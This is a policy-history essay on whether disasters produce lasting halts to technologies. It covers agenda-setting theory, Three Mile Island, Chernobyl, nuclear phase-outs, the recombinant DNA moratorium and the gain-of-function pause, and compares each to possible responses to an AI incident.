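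Preparation matters even more in John Kingdon's account of policymaking, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three streams that develop largely independently: problems people want officials to solve, proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood and the party in power. A policy window is a short period in which an advocate can bring all three together. A disaster may open a window by making a problem urgent, but specialists rarely have time to invent a good proposal before the window closes. It can close when officials think they have done enough, an attempt to pass a law fails, or the people in office change. This supports the advice of some of Elmore's readers to have policy proposals ready before a disaster.

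*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, tries to explain why policy stays the same for years and then changes abruptly. According to their theory of punctuated equilibrium, a legislature can't attend to everything at once, so it leaves most subjects to a small group of committee members, officials and industry representatives. These people often share a favourable view of the industry and make only minor changes. A disaster can spread a damaging view of the industry outside this group. Other committees and the courts then get involved, their activity attracts more attention, and policy may change a great deal in a short time. It then becomes stable again under a new group, with new rules and agencies.

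This leaves open which way policy will change. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) uses data on 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty US states between 1990 and 2014 to compare changes in states that had a mass shooting with changes in states that did not. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Each additional death increased the number of bills by about 2.3 per cent. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13 per cent of gun deaths, so legislators were evidently responding to more than the total number of victims.

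Although mass shootings led to more bills, Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of laws that tightened gun restrictions. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws that loosened restrictions roughly doubled. Their method can't detect a response that occurred in every state at once, such as a federal law or a national change of mood. Their results on tightening and loosening also cover only 37 per cent of the laws, mainly because the two people who classified each law often disagreed, so they could have missed a modest increase in stricter laws.

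The study still gives reason not to assume that attention to a danger leads to restrictions on it. Legislators who already favoured the AI industry could respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack by speeding up permits for data centres, in the hope of better AI defences. How well each side is organised may also affect the response. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expected supporters of stricter gun laws to have specific policies ready whenever the issue returned to the news, which their movement had been unable to do in the past.

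### What remains after people lose interest

The main reason to doubt that declining attention is decisive is that a government may need the public's attention only once. If it creates an agency or passes a law while people are alarmed, either can outlast their interest. Downs wrote that institutions and programmes from the period of intense interest "almost always persist", and gave the example of the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government had created for its War on Poverty. Another agency soon replaced the office, in 1975, and Congress abolished that agency in 1981, but some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for young children, survived elsewhere in government.

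*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea of a cycle on a larger scale. It recorded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, which supports Downs's idea. The peaks came during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. But in five areas with enough data on both sides of the peak, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it.

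That average should be read with some caution. It includes defence, which peaked in the 1940s and whose later activity may owe more to the Cold War than to any lasting effect of public attention. It leaves out housing, which peaked in the same decade and was about as active in later decades as it had been in the 1930s. A reorganisation can also move officials between departments without changing what they do. Still, as Peters and Hogwood point out, agencies do not automatically disappear when the public loses interest or discovers what they cost. They have budgets, and their staff and often clients have reasons to defend them.

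An AI agency created after a disaster could enforce a halt for years with little public support if it had the power to forbid training runs. If it could only issue licences, it could last just as long while AI development continued. The wording legislators chose in the first months would therefore matter more than how long the public stayed angry.

A second incident could also renew public attention. Suppose that attention has a half-life of eight weeks and that an equally shocking AI incident happens every thirteen weeks. About 32 per cent of the original attention would remain just before the second incident. As attention left over from earlier incidents accumulated, the low point before each new incident would rise towards 48 per cent of the peak that a single incident produces. Legislators would never face the nearly indifferent public that the table shows after a year.

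The calculation assumes that the tenth incident shocks people as much as the first. In the model of Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, people lose interest in a topic as they see more about it, and regain interest as they forget what they saw. So frequent incidents might bore the public, while one after a long quiet period could alarm people almost as much as the first.

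## Did Three Mile Island stop nuclear power?

American utilities had nearly stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979. After it, they ordered none for about thirty years, and many people conclude that the accident ended the industry's growth. If they are right, an accident that did almost no physical harm to the public held back a technology long after most people had stopped thinking about it.

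### The accident

The plant had two reactors on an island in the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. The accident began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Pumps that supplied water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped, the reactor shut down automatically, and a valve opened to relieve the rising pressure. The valve then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed.

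Cooling water was now escaping as steam. The operators did not know this, and no instrument showed them how much water covered the reactor's core. Other readings suggested that the system was filling up, so they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted.

Very little radiation reached the public. A federal task group estimated in *Population dose and health impact of the accident at the Three Mile Island Nuclear Station* (1979) that the 2,164,000 people living within 50 miles received a combined dose of 3,300 person-rem, or about 1.5 millirem each. The NRC puts the average at about 1 millirem, compared with about 6 for a chest X-ray. A person standing at the edge of the site would have received less than 100 millirem, roughly what people in the area get from natural sources in a year. Later studies found no detectable health effects.

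Nobody could be sure of this at the time. Officials gave conflicting accounts for several days, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave.

### What the government stopped

The NRC first turned to the seven operating reactors at other sites designed by Babcock & Wilcox, which had also designed Unit 2. In the spring of 1979 it kept these reactors out of service, generally for weeks or a few months, while their owners changed equipment and procedures and retrained operators.

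The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stopped issuing operating licences to newly built plants. It began to allow fuel loading and low-power tests again in February 1980, and granted the first new full-power licence that August, about seventeen months after the accident. Utilities could keep building reactors during the pause.

Three Mile Island's Unit 1, which the accident had not damaged, stayed shut much longer, until 1985 (Pell, Hearty and Allard, 2022, *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?*, Physics Today).

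Two weeks after the accident, President Carter set up a twelve-member commission to investigate, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report, published in October 1979, called for fundamental changes in how companies ran reactors and how the government supervised them, but did not recommend a halt to construction.

Most of the lasting response was new requirements. The NRC made plants improve their relief valves and automatic shutdown systems, retrain their operators, and hold regular emergency drills. It also stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. The industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Companies could still build and run reactors if they met the requirements, and Congress never prohibited new ones.

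### Orders had already collapsed

The collapse in American reactor orders began five years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have caused it. Utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973, but fewer than five a year from 1975 to 1978. They placed their last order in 1978 and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973 (Koomey and Hultman, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, 2011).

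Utilities eventually cancelled more than half of the reactors they ordered, and about 40 per cent of those cancellations came before 1979, the year of the accident. The accident could have contributed to the other 60 per cent, but so could anything else that made reactors less attractive at the time.

Meanwhile the number of working reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990, by the federal government's count, because plants that utilities had ordered in the late 1960s and early 1970s were still opening. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) claim in a draft paper that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet and stifled innovation in nuclear physics. The first claim is hard to reconcile with these counts if it refers to the 1980s. It is more plausible for later decades, when the supply of half-built reactors had run out and nobody had ordered replacements.

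When an accident appears to take effect depends on whether we count reactor orders or openings. A utility that stopped ordering reactors in 1979 might still open one in 1987, so the size of the fleet reflects decisions made about a decade earlier.

### Why utilities lost interest

Koomey and Hultman think that several economic changes, taken together, mattered more than the accident.

The first was that demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. It grew by about 7 per cent a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, but by only about 3 per cent after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. Over ten years, growth of 7 per cent a year almost doubles demand, while 3 per cent raises it by about a third. A utility that had ordered reactors in expectation of 7 per cent growth would have no customers for much of their output.

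Spare capacity shows that this happened. Utilities normally aim for 15 to 20 per cent more generating capacity than they need at peak demand. The national figure jumped to 27 per cent in 1974, reached 35 per cent in 1975 and stayed above 30 per cent until at least 1984.

Interest rates also rose, peaking at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. High rates are particularly damaging to a nuclear plant, because the owner spends most of the money years before selling any electricity. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion at 10 per cent and repays nothing until the plant opens. It will owe about $1.6 billion if construction takes five years and $2.6 billion if it takes ten.

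The industry caused some of its own problems. Companies rushed to build larger reactors before they had learned from the smaller ones, and sometimes began construction with as little as 10 per cent of the design finished. Then a 1978 federal law opened the market to independent power companies, whose output rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. Utilities no longer had to build every plant themselves, and in a competitive market, investors rather than captive customers would pay if a reactor ran over budget.

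The accident did make some reactors slower and more expensive to build. Among plants that utilities began between 1966 and 1972, the quickest took around five years. The shortest construction time rose sharply for plants begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. Koomey and Hultman suggest that the plants begun in 1973 and 1974 may have been at the worst stage in 1979, because enough had been built that new safety rules meant expensive alterations. However, utilities could also have slowed work on these plants because demand was low. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

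The accident also hurt the industry's reputation, because nuclear companies had assured the public that such an accident could not happen. The damage to its reputation might have discouraged orders for longer than the new rules did. But a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already damaged the industry's credibility in 1975, and in 1981 engineers discovered that builders had installed pipe supports the wrong way round at Diablo Canyon in California.

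Koomey and Hultman make a strong case that the accident did not start nuclear power's decline, but they have less evidence about how much it prolonged the decline. They compare dates and national trends, and acknowledge that properly testing the role of demand would require data from individual states. Even without the accident, a recovery would have been difficult because growth in electricity demand slowed further in the 1990s and a company that needed more capacity could build a gas plant in about two years.

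### Chernobyl and the democracies

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986, was far more serious. The wreckage released radioactive material for about nine days, and the wind carried some of it as far as Scandinavia and the Welsh mountains. Chernobyl rates 7, the maximum, on the international scale of nuclear accidents, and Three Mile Island rates 5.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) examines whether Chernobyl slowed reactor building around the world. The preliminary study covers all 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear power plant. It compares the yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl. It counts fifteen of the countries as democracies, based on a score of at least 8 out of 10 on a standard democracy index in 1985. These democracies had 294 of the 363 reactors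 then operating.

The table gives the estimated change in a country's yearly reactor growth after Chernobyl. The second column adjusts for income per person, and the third for each country's long-term trend.

| Countries | Basic estimate | Adjusted for income | Adjusted for trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 others | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

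Every figure except the +0.01 is statistically significant. By the basic estimate, the fifteen democracies together added about ten fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl than before it. Growth in the other countries either did not change or fell by much less, but they had already been building fewer reactors.

This method attributes to Chernobyl any change that happened around the same time. Low demand and high costs had stopped American orders by 1978, so fewer American reactors would have opened from the late 1980s even without the accident. A reactor due to open in 1987 had already been ordered when Chernobyl exploded, so the accident could only have delayed the work or led the owner to abandon it. An earlier paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, which fits the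 timing better than a fall in orders.

The evidence about politics is more direct. In the United States, Makarin and colleagues compared the votes of the same members of Congress before and after the accident. Donations from fossil-fuel companies had no clear connection with support for nuclear power before the accident, but afterward members who received more of this money were less likely to vote for it. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but not more likely to speak about other questions of public safety. Coal and oil companies had opposed nuclear power for decades, and the accident seems to have given them a better argument and perhaps a larger audience.

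Public support for nuclear power has fallen after accidents. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of it fell from 35 to 22 per cent just after Chernobyl. American support fell from 62 per cent in 2010, the year before the March 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, to 44 per cent in 2016, though other things could have changed people's minds over those six years.

World nuclear capacity kept rising after Chernobyl, but more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026). Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type, and the Chernobyl plant kept producing electricity until December 2000. In the democracies, owners ran old reactors past their planned retirement because there were few new ones to replace them. Makarin and colleagues find that these older plants were more likely to have accidents, so the reaction to Chernobyl may have made some of the remaining industry more dangerous.

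Fukushima had a more immediate effect in Japan. The country took all its reactors out of service and had no nuclear electricity from September 2013 until it began restarting reactors in August 2015.

### Three national phase-outs

Sweden, Italy and Germany went further than the United States and decided to give up nuclear power altogether.

| Country | Decision | What happened to the reactors | Position in 2026 |
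|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Referendum in 1980, after Three Mile Island | The number rose from six to twelve by 1985; the government closed two, in 1999 and 2005 | Parliament ended the phase-out in 2010 |
| Italy | Referendum in 1987, after Chernobyl | All four had closed by 1990 | Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to prepare for new reactors |
| Germany | Law of 2011, after Fukushima | Eight closed in 2011 and the last three in April 2023 | None has reopened |

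In 1980, Swedish voters chose among three proposals, all of which involved an eventual phase-out of nuclear power. Parliament then set a deadline of 2010. The most popular proposal let the country finish the reactors it was already building, so its fleet doubled after the vote. Nuclear power soon supplied close to half of Sweden's electricity, which made closing the plants much more expensive.

Chernobyl renewed the pressure. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared radioactive contamination with election results across Sweden, adjusting for what voters had thought of nuclear power before the accident. People in areas with more fallout were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament for the first time in 1988. The party lost all its seats three years later, before any reactor had closed. The phase-out remained official policy for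 thirty years and closed two of the twelve reactors in that time.

Italy's decision lasted longer and was more thorough. A government tried to revive nuclear power in the late 2000s, but voters rejected it again in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. The Senate approved a return on September 23, 2026, by 81 votes to 51, almost 39 years after the first referendum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026), the law gives the government twelve months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites. It does not authorise anyone to build a reactor.

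Italy could give up its four reactors relatively easily because it could import electricity, some of it from nuclear plants in neighbouring countries. The main arguments for restarting nuclear power are that imports are expensive and demand is growing. In a June poll described in Reuters' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni's plan to restart nuclear power*, 51 per cent of Italians favoured a restart, but most did not want a plant near their homes.

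Germany responded fastest to the Fukushima accident. Within a week, the government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down, and within four months parliament passed a law to phase out nuclear power. But Germany had been debating the question for decades. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's coalition had postponed the closures only months before Fukushima. The accident revived an existing plan that a well-established party supported, so Germany's response is poor evidence that a disaster alone can produce a ban so quickly.

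### The restart of Unit 1

Three Mile Island may soon produce electricity again, this time for the AI industry. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Unit 1 for twenty years to match the demand from its data centres. The owner, Constellation Energy, is spending $1.6 billion on the restart, helped by a $1 billion federal loan, and has renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center.

The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026 and found no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation still needed the agency to approve an exemption and three changes to its licence. The NRC must also give permission before fuel goes into the reactor (Tom's Hardware, *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*). The company expects to deliver 835 megawatts in 2027, although no reactor is known to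 have generated electricity again after its owner began decommissioning it.

Reopening Unit 1 is weak evidence that public fear of nuclear power has gone, because that fear did not close the reactor in 2019. Unit 1 had already restarted once after the accident, in 1985, and it then ran for 34 years. KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* reports that Exelon, which owned the reactor in 2019, closed it because it was losing money and Pennsylvania's legislators would not subsidise it.

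Some local people still oppose the restart, including Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group that grew out of the accident. Its president says in The National's *Microsoft-backed Three Mile Island reboot meets data centre backlash* (2026) that almost all of 440 public comments opposed letting the plant take more water from the river. But opponents now complain about taxpayers' money and data centres as well as safety, so if they stopped the restart, it would be hard to say how much the 1979 accident contributed.

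New reactors are better evidence of a recovery. In 2012 the NRC approved construction of two in Georgia, the first such approval since the 1970s, and their estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to $23 billion while they were still under construction. So far in 2026 it has issued three construction permits for advanced reactors, including one in Texas that will make steam for a chemical plant, according to Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*. American companies took more than three decades to start building reactors from scratch again, and cost is still a serious obstacle.

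### How a backlash can work without a ban

The accident at Three Mile Island did not stop nuclear power by itself, but the reaction to it could do lasting damage because the industry was already weak. Reactors cost so much that a modest increase could make a project unprofitable. They also took so long to build that regulators could change the rules, and interest could accumulate, before they earned anything. A utility that gave up on a reactor could burn coal or gas instead, so its customers hardly noticed. Opponents could therefore block new reactors by continuing to raise their cost, without winning a vote against nuclear power.

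Sweden shows how much the last feature matters. Swedes voted to abandon nuclear power, but the country depended on its reactors and kept most of them. In the United States, new orders disappeared without any such vote.

AI development shares the first feature. Training a frontier model is expensive, and the data centres it needs require land, electricity and local consent. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor approved stricter conditions for companies that want to build data centres, even though he supports the restart of Unit 1. Enough rules of this kind could slow further growth in computing power and make it more expensive, even if no government bans AI.

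But developers can train a new model in months, so regulators have much less time to intervene than they do while a reactor is being built. AI companies that give up on better models also have no substitute to sell, whereas a utility that gives up on nuclear power can sell electricity from gas. And if AI systems become able to do most of the research that improves them, companies will have reason to spend far more on computing power than they do now.

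Higher costs would also do little to stop projects that are almost finished. The American reactor fleet grew for more than a decade after utilities placed their last orders. AI companies could likewise finish the data centres they had already started, and a few years of research using them might be enough for an intelligence explosion.

Finally, a backlash that works by raising costs affects only the countries where it happens. Makarin and colleagues cite figures from around 2019 showing 51 reactors under construction worldwide, only five of them in the United States or western and central Europe. China was finishing its reactors in four to six years, for about $2 billion each.

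## Why did the moratorium on recombinant DNA end so soon?

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked scientists around the world to stop certain genetic experiments, although nobody had been harmed. The scientists complied, but after only seven months, rules that allowed most of the work replaced the moratorium. By 1982 the US government had exempted most experiments from those rules.

### What biologists feared

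Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes a typical experiment. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its chromosome. The researcher cuts up DNA from another organism, such as a frog, in the same way. The cut ends are sticky, so the two kinds of DNA join, and a second enzyme seals the joints. The researcher then puts the combined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

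The bacterium was usually *E. coli*. Some strains live in the human gut and can exchange DNA with other bacteria, including ones that cause disease. Biologists worried that a gene added in the laboratory might spread this way and make an infection untreatable, or give people cancer. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already put off some of his work because a colleague feared that genes from a tumour virus could get into *E. coli* and infect laboratory staff, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

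### What the moratorium covered

Scientists formally raised the worry at the Gordon Research Conference on nucleic acids in New Hampshire in June 1973. Singer and Soll (1973) wrote to the National Academy of Sciences on the participants' behalf, asking only for a committee to study the problem. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* nonetheless dates the call for a suspension to this meeting.

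That committee, with Berg as chairman, published its answer in the journal Science on July 26, 1974, thirteen months after the conference. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

1. Making plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics.
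2. Joining DNA from cancer-causing viruses, or from other animal viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

They also asked colleagues to think carefully before putting animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to postpone it. A laboratory could therefore follow the moratorium and still put fruit-fly genes into *E. coli*.

The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It wanted scientists to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading, and it proposed an international meeting early the next year. So the moratorium began with conditions for ending it and an approximate date for discussing them. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that all of them observed it.

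About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in late February 1975, with some lawyers and sixteen journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead with safeguards.

### From a ban to graded permission

The Asilomar scientists could agree to resume the research because they had found a way to match precautions to risk instead of simply allowing or banning the work. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, sorted experiments into four levels of estimated risk and set precautions for each. At the lowest level, staff had to wear lab coats and could not eat or smoke while they worked. At the highest, they had to pass through air locks and shower on the way out, and the laboratory had to filter or burn its exhaust air.

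The second kind of precaution was biological. Geneticists at the meeting realised they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so an escape would matter much less. Only a short list of experiments remained off limits, such as copying toxin genes or the genes of highly dangerous germs.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded most of the research, turned these proposals into detailed guidelines and issued them on June 23, 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar. The guidelines assigned most permitted experiments a physical containment level from P1 to P4, and those using *E. coli* also got a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. EK2 required bacteria altered so that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required tests on animals to confirm this.

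The guidelines still banned six kinds of experiment, including releasing any recombinant organism into the environment, and they also delayed some permitted work. Singer reports that by January 1977 the NIH had certified only one weakened strain of *E. coli*, for use with either of two plasmids, and one weakened virus for carrying DNA. Nobody had yet submitted anything for EK3 certification.

Containment levels are easier to relax than a ban. Someone who wanted to do a forbidden experiment had to persuade colleagues to lift the moratorium, but under the guidelines the same person could argue that P3 was too strict and P2 was enough. The Asilomar statement recommended starting with strict standards and changing them as estimates of risk changed.

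### The Cambridge moratorium

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on Harvard University's plan for a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked Harvard, warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory.

On July 7, 1976, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium (Science for the People, *Current Opinion*, 1976). It applied only to P3 and P4 experiments, so work at lower containment levels continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists and activists, objected that these supposedly safer experiments could be more dangerous to residents if the official risk estimates were wrong, because they had fewer barriers around them.

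The city also set up a review board of residents, including a nun, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager explained why he had not chosen biologists. Scientists disagreed about the danger, and he thought it would be hard to find any who had not already made up their minds.

The council extended the moratorium another three months while the board heard about 75 hours of testimony, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The board decided unanimously that the research could proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. On February 7, 1977, seven months after the first vote, the council made nearly all of the board's recommendations law. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then voted with everyone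 else.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) kept one prohibition, on experiments that required stricter containment than P3 with EK2. Offenders faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratory. Eight other cities and two states also passed laws on the research.

These laws did not drive the industry away. The biotechnology company Biogen opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1983, and an official told Cambridge Day that it did so partly because the city already understood the field and had rules for it. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Bob Neer, a resident who helped write the rules for private companies, recalled that the scientists' willingness to stop their experiments had alarmed people because they took it as an admission of guilt.

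### Why Congress passed no law

The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on its own laboratories and the researchers it funded. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, but a private company could legally ignore them. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that covering all research would require a law.

Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978. Some would have required laboratories to obtain licences, and others would have stopped the research until its risks had been assessed. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that two major bills, S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, got through committee. Neither reached a floor vote. A more modest bill in 1980, which would only have required companies and other laboratories outside the guidelines to report their work to the government, also failed.

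Scientists had lobbied hard against the bills. Singer (1977) told one of the sponsors in January that the guidelines made a federal law unnecessary. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, recalls that scientists paid little attention until the agency read some of them the proposed penalties. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he says that legislators gradually lost their enthusiasm after that. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones, and some were content to let scientists regulate themselves.

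### How the guidelines came apart

The moratorium ended quickly, but the guidelines that replaced it stayed in force longer than many of the scientists who had asked for them wanted. Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revising within six months. The revision took thirty months, because the NIH had not included a procedure for changing them. Officials had to hold hearings and write an environmental impact statement, and environmental groups pressed for more safeguards.

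| Stage | Dates | Length | What was off limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary moratorium | July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months | Two types of experiment |
| Asilomar recommendations | February 1975 to June 1976 | 16 months | A short list of the most dangerous experiments |
| First NIH guidelines | June 1976 to January 1979 | 30 months | Six kinds of experiment |
| Cambridge moratorium | July 1976 to February 1977 | 7 months | P3 and P4 work in one city |
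| Relaxation of the guidelines | January 1979 to April 1982 | 39 months | Progressively less |

The revised guidelines, which took effect on January 2, 1979, exempted many experiments and reduced the containment required for others. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed the rules for some experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that researchers used in about 80 per cent of studies. It relaxed the rules again that November and exempted research with the strain in July 1981.

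By then David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, was proposing to make the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17–3 for a compromise that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and still required prior review of some experiments.

This retreat happened partly because scientists wanted to get on with their work. Fredrickson writes that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists" even before the NIH issued its guidelines, little more than a year after the conference. That was partly why he issued the guidelines without waiting for the environmental impact statement.

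Estimates of the danger also fell. In June 1977, the NIH held a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what biologists knew about the bacteria. Experts on infection thought it very unlikely that *E. coli* K-12 could cause an epidemic, and Fredrickson regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more of them before writing the rules. So the estimates fell partly because the NIH asked different people, and some of the reassuring knowledge had already been available. They also fell because no experiment with *E. coli* had caused any harm by 1979.

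Fredrickson complains in the preface to his memoir that the precautions restricted experiments so severely that they hampered attempts to measure the real risk. Opponents sued to stop a government study designed to measure that risk, but in March 1978 a court refused to block it.

Commercial interest came too late to explain the end of the moratorium. The Asilomar statement noted that nobody had yet put the techniques to practical use, and Genentech, the first well-known company to do so, was founded only in 1976. One of its founders, Herbert Boyer, had signed the 1974 letter. In 1978 the company announced that its bacteria had produced human insulin.

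Money probably did help relax the later rules. Shortly after the guidelines appeared in June 1976, Stanford asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to review its policy on patenting recombinant DNA inventions (NIH, *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support*, 1977). In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that companies could patent living things made by genetic engineering. By then, Genentech and the drug company Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting production plans to the NIH committee.

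Critics questioned how much of this was necessary. Testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) argued that pig insulin was good enough for most patients and that slaughterhouses could collect more of it. But supporters of the research could still point to a specific medicine it might produce, while the epidemic people feared was hypothetical.

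### Successful caution or a way to avoid legislation?

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of responsible behaviour. They stopped before anyone was hurt, discussed the danger in front of journalists and resumed with precautions that they could relax as they learned more. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, defends this view in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He thinks that Asilomar and the committee delayed the research by two or three years at most, and that this was reasonable when nobody could estimate the risk. He also thinks the scientists' candour increased public trust, although, judging by Neer's memory of Cambridge, it frightened some people first.

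A less flattering view is that scientists regulated themselves to keep legislators out. The people who wanted to do the experiments chose the guests at Asilomar and wrote the first rules, and an agency that paid for the research then enforced them. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called this a conflict of interest. Science for the People wanted to stop all experiments that moved genes between species that don't naturally exchange them, until the public could decide democratically whether the experiments should continue.

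The history partly supports this view. Scientists campaigned against legislation, and Fredrickson made clear that he preferred guidelines, which he could change more easily than a law. The debate also focused on accidental escape. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that people had ignored bioterrorism. When the NIH committee considered biological weapons in June 1982, it decided that an existing treaty covered them.

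But the scientists did not get everything they wanted. Fredrickson insisted on public hearings that many of them resented, and his staff drafted the first federal bill, mainly to override local rules. In late 1978 the government added fourteen members to the NIH committee, including six who were not biologists. Self-regulation became more public partly because legislators and local councils were threatening to take over.

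Researchers have not accidentally created an epidemic with recombinant DNA, but that doesn't show the moratorium was needed. If the experiments were never very dangerous, there would probably have been no epidemic without it either. Asilomar was a sensible response to uncertainty given what biologists knew in 1975, though by what they learned later it was a false alarm that delayed research.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

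The recombinant DNA moratorium is poor evidence about what would follow an AI disaster, because it did not follow a disaster. Nobody had to care for victims or assign blame, and researchers themselves were the first to demand a halt. The moratorium does show that experts can stop a line of work, at least briefly, in response to an argument alone.

They could do so partly because they were few and depended on the same source of money. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA techniques on two patients without permission in 1980, the NIH penalised him through his existing grants and for three years made it harder for him to get new ones. AI companies, some of which paused work voluntarily in 2026, rely mainly on investors and customers, who may leave if a company stops for too long.

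Biologists relaxed their rules as the feared epidemic came to seem less likely. AI researchers might not find similar reassurance. If AI systems became more capable during a pause, or researchers found new dangers in existing ones, rules graded by risk, like the biologists', could become stricter.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

A later halt in biology did follow accidents. In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a laboratory on the NIH campus. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It asked scientists who already had funding for such work to pause it voluntarily.

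Critics had been campaigning against gain-of-function research since 2011, when two teams announced they had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The accidents strengthened the critics' case, though neither had involved such research.

The funding pause lasted 38 months, more than five times as long as the 1974 moratorium, although the NIH exempted some projects. It ended in December 2017, after the Department of Health and Human Services had created a procedure for reviewing the riskiest experiments before funding them. As with recombinant DNA, officials replaced the pause with conditional permission. The pause never covered privately funded laboratories or research that other countries funded.

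This time the conditional permission did not last. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and to suspend it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. He gave them 120 days, but they missed the September 2025 deadline. The unresolved argument over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory helped bring back a halt that the government had ended more than seven years earlier.

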